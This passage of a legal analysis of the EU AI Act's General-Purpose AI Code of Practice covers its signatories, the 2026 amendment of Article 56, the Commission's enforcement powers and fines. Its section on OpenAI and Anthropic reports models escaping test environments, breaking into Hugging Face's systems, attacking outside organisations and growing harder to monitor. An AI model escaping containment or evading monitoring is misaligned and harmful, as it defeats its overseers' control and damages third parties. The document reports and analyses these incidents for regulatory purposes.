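For a new Grok model with systemic risk, xAI would send the AI Office the framework and model report that the safety chapter requires. It would have to explain separately how it documents the model and respects copyright opt-outs. It could use the Code's public documentation form, but would have to show that the form satisfied Article 53 in its case.

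Article 56(7) lets some providers sign up for the Article 53 duties alone, but the Act does not clearly provide for the reverse, which is what xAI did. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway and announced that the company would have to show compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means".

Accepting a signature for only part of the Code was sensible. The three chapters correspond to different duties, and if the AI Office had refused, it would have lost a commitment on the risks that worry it most. But partial signing weakens the Code as a package, because a company can choose the chapter that suits it and contest the rest. So far xAI is the only partial signatory the Commission lists.

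### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 26 full signatories on 4 August 2025 and named xAI in a separate note. The full signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI from Europe. Many of the others were small firms, for which the safety chapter was unlikely to matter.

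Meta had announced on 18 July that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that the Code would hold back the development and use of advanced models in Europe.

Kaplan's complaint about scope has some substance, as the dispute over external evaluation shows. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that doesn't sign the code knows less about what the AI Office will accept. Meta may have preferred to defend its own methods rather than promise to follow specific measures and have the regulator check each one.

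No Chinese developer signed, and none has appeared on the later lists, although DeepSeek and Alibaba, for instance, release models that people in the EU can download. Their absence does not necessarily mean that they considered the Code and rejected it, as Meta did. The Commission mainly offers signatories lighter supervision, which is worth little to a company that does not expect close supervision. A Chinese developer that places a GPAI model on the EU market has the same duties as a European provider, with the same exemptions for open-source models.

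The list grew slightly and then shrank:

| Date of list | Full signatories | New names | Names no longer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
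| September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

The European Commission counted xAI separately each time, which is why some reports from early 2026 put the total at 29. Eight names disappeared from the Commission's list between April and 1 August 2026, and the Commission added no explanation to the list. The Commission's power to fine GPAI providers began on 2 August, so some companies may have withdrawn before then. The AI Office may also have removed firms that had signed as potential providers but never placed a model on the market.

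The change made little difference to the Code's reach. None of the eight was a major model developer. In September 2026 the European Commission's list still included the large American companies and Mistral AI. xAI was still listed for only one chapter, and Meta was still not on it.

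## The amendment of Article 56 and the first enforcement, 2026

A new version of Article 56(6) entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the Commission gained the power to fine GPAI providers on 2 August. The amendment was a small part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed and simplified the rules on high-risk AI systems. The stated aim of the original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was to reduce the burden on businesses and authorities without lowering protection.

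### The old and new paragraph 6

| | 2024 text | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors whether a code achieves its objectives | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission and the Board |
| Who assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
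| Whether the Commission can give a code general validity | Yes, by implementing act | No |

The amendment reduces the Board's role in assessing codes. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office and the Board had to assess a code together, and the Act had no rule for a disagreement between them. Now the Commission decides. It must take the Board's opinion seriously and would need good reasons to depart from it, but the opinion is not binding. For example, if a revised code no longer required providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, the Commission could find it adequate even if the Board objected. Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" makes no legal difference, because the Act already treated the two as the same.

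The new wording is close to what happened in August 2025, when the Commission adopted its own opinion and the Board confirmed the Code separately. Member states have also lost a possible vote, because the old wording required the Commission to put any grant of general validity to their committee. They still vote on common rules under paragraph 9.

### What general validity could have meant

On the broadest interpretation, general validity would have made a code binding even on providers that had not signed it, as some governments extend collective wage agreements to employers who took no part in negotiating them. This interpretation is unlikely to be correct, because paragraph 9 allows the Commission to impose common rules only if a code is late or inadequate. Those conditions would be pointless if the Commission could make any code compulsory by approving it.

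The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses the same phrase for codes of conduct on handling personal data, which suggests a narrower meaning. A national authority approves such a code, and the Commission can then declare it valid throughout the Union, but companies still choose whether to join. Union-wide validity is useful under the GDPR because dozens of national and regional authorities enforce it. It would have achieved little for GPAI models, because only the Commission enforces the rules for them.

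The power could still have removed the doubt about the word "approved" in Article 53(4), since an implementing act would clearly have counted as approval. But the Commission appears never to have used it. On its page about the Code, the Commission mentions only that it and the Board confirmed the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool". The Digital Omnibus also has no transitional rule for a code that already had general validity, which the legislators would probably have included if such a code had existed.

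### The reasons in recital 41

The European Parliament and Council explained the deletion in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus. They wanted the Commission to set uniform conditions by implementing act only where this was "strictly necessary". In their view, codes of practice did not meet that test because such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Parliament and the Council removed a similar power over codes on labelling AI-generated content for the same reason.

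The recital also states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate" under Article 56(6). This supports the Commission's practice since 2025 and largely settles the argument about what "approved" means, because no other kind of approval now exists.

However, Recital 41 says that providers may rely on codes under Articles 53(4) and 54(2), and the second reference is a mistake. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative, and its second paragraph requires them to enable that representative to do the job. The legislators almost certainly meant Article 55(2), which allows providers of models with systemic risk to rely on a code. The mistake has no practical effect because Article 55(2) applies whether or not a recital mentions it.

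### Why paragraph 9 still names the AI Office

The legislators did not amend paragraph 9, so the Commission may still adopt common rules if "the AI Office" finds a code inadequate. The reference to the Office does not matter, because the Act defines the Office as part of the Commission. Paragraphs 6 and 9 are now more consistent, because paragraph 9 always referred to the Office's own assessment and paragraph 6 no longer requires a joint one.

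Keeping paragraph 9 also gives some support to the view that the Commission can still replace an inadequate code. In July 2026 the legislators were looking for unnecessary powers to remove. They deleted the power to give a code general validity but kept the fallback in paragraph 9, even though the deadline of 2 August 2025 had passed almost a year before. This is weak evidence, since legislators often leave expired provisions in a law, but it supports the same reading as the paragraph's wording.

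### The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026

The European Commission had promised to enforce "full compliance" once the good-faith period for signatories ended. It can now demand documents and information, evaluate models, and order a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. For an evaluation, the European Commission can demand as much access as the provider gives its own employees, including to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. It may also appoint independent experts, after checking their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

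The Commission can do all this without opening formal proceedings, which it needs only when considering a fine. In that case, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case. It can reopen the case if, for instance, the provider gave it misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

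The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A provider might well challenge such an order in court, because the Commission based its rules for these proceedings on Article 101, which does not mention interim measures.

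Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff, so it does not qualify for the extra time. Neither do any of the newest models, although companies that still offer older ones may benefit.

### Fines and the Code

Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus did not change this cap. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figures.

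Suppose Halden, the imaginary company from the earlier examples, has a turnover of €200 million. Three per cent of that is €6 million, so the maximum fine is the higher figure of €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. With a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. The 3% figure is the higher of the two once turnover exceeds €500 million.

The fixed amount therefore affects small providers most. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, uses the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized companies. The Digital Omnibus extended that rule to small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large for that category, but Article 101 has no such rule for either group.

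The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access to a model, or ignores a measure the Commission has ordered. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself grounds for a fine. If Halden had signed the Code and protected its weights less well than the Code requires, the Commission would still have to show that Halden's cybersecurity was inadequate under Article 55. Halden's failure to carry out a measure it had agreed to would be useful evidence.

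When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. Article 101 contains no formula for weighing these commitments and does not require a lower fine because of them. A reduction seems reasonable for a company that carried out its commitments and made a mistake, but a signatory that ignored them could hardly expect one.

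### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, had found the Office very cooperative before August. He concluded from the requests that the Office now expected providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, the Office is applying the Code as a baseline in practice, as its advice on gap analyses suggested.

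The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead a recipient. The Digital Omnibus's new rules on AI systems use "simple request" for a request that a company may decline to answer, although any answer it gives must be correct. The rules on GPAI models make no such distinction, and under Article 91 a provider must supply the information that the Commission requests.

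The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream providers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. These give it sources of information other than the model providers. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful because the experts removed the Code's separate requirement for whistleblower protection.

### How the Code is being interpreted

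Signatories had some warning of what the AI Office would ask. At the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how providers could study the use of their models after release to monitor them and assess systemic risks. Participants also discussed the copyright chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered, among other subjects, monitoring how models are used.

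Companies outside the Taskforce do not get the same opportunity as members to question the regulator, which may still compare their methods with the same measures.

The European Commission published its report on Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026. This commitment requires signatories to decide who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The report concentrates on the division of responsibility, where it found the greatest need for clarification. The Code distinguishes four roles:

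- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks of particular models.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the risk owners and checking their work.
- **Assurance:** checking independently whether the whole process is adequate.

At Halden, a board committee could take on oversight, and the executive in charge of a model could be responsible for its risks. A chief risk officer would provide support and monitoring, and internal auditors would provide assurance. The report includes a detailed checklist for dividing up these roles and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

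The report interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, using its ordinary wording, context and purpose, along with principles of EU law such as proportionality. Signatories will probably treat the report as a guide to what the AI Office expects, although neither the report nor the Code binds them.

The Code's text has not changed since July 2025. Its first review is due by the summer of 2027, and the European Commission can issue guidance in the meantime. So far it has clarified the Code through the Taskforce and through publications such as the report on Commitment 8. Issuing guidance is faster than negotiating a new text and does not require companies to sign again. But guidance cannot add commitments to the Code, so if the events of summer 2026 make a new one necessary, the Commission will need a formal update.

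### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews's reporting, explains that the companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

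In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises an article in Rapporteur.

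On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Both companies had signed the whole Code, but the Office still asked them the most searching questions it is known to have asked. The incidents also come close to two of the four risks named in the Code, loss of control and cyber offence. But the Office may know little about a model still in testing, because it sees the test results only around the time of release.

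A case against either company would face a serious legal obstacle. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

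The Commission's best answer is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as their sale and use. This argument is strong if the model was already on the market when the incident happened, but much weaker if the company never released it. In November 2025 the Commission recognised that companies needed guidance on the research exemptions and promised to prioritise it, but its examples were medicines and medical devices.

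Timing could also limit any fine against OpenAI. Its duties had applied since August 2025, but the break-in happened in July 2026, before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a penalty for the break-in would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a failure that continued after that date, such as not correcting an inadequate risk assessment.

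### Staff and self-declarations

The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newspaper found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German MEP and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

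Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results, and wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

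This criticism is largely fair, since the Code lets companies set their own risk criteria and run most of the tests. The Commission can use its access to models to check the results itself, but it needs staff to do so. A unit of 40 people could carefully read the reports of the 5 to 15 companies that the experts expected the safety chapter to cover. Repeating the companies' evaluations would be much harder, even with outside experts.

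Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and that the Commission stands ready to take "all necessary steps", but neither statement addresses the point about staff. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by moving existing staff, but these were for its new tasks under the Digital Omnibus, such as supervising certain AI systems. The legislators responded more directly by adding a paragraph to Article 64 requiring that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement. The paragraph applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU's annual budget negotiations.
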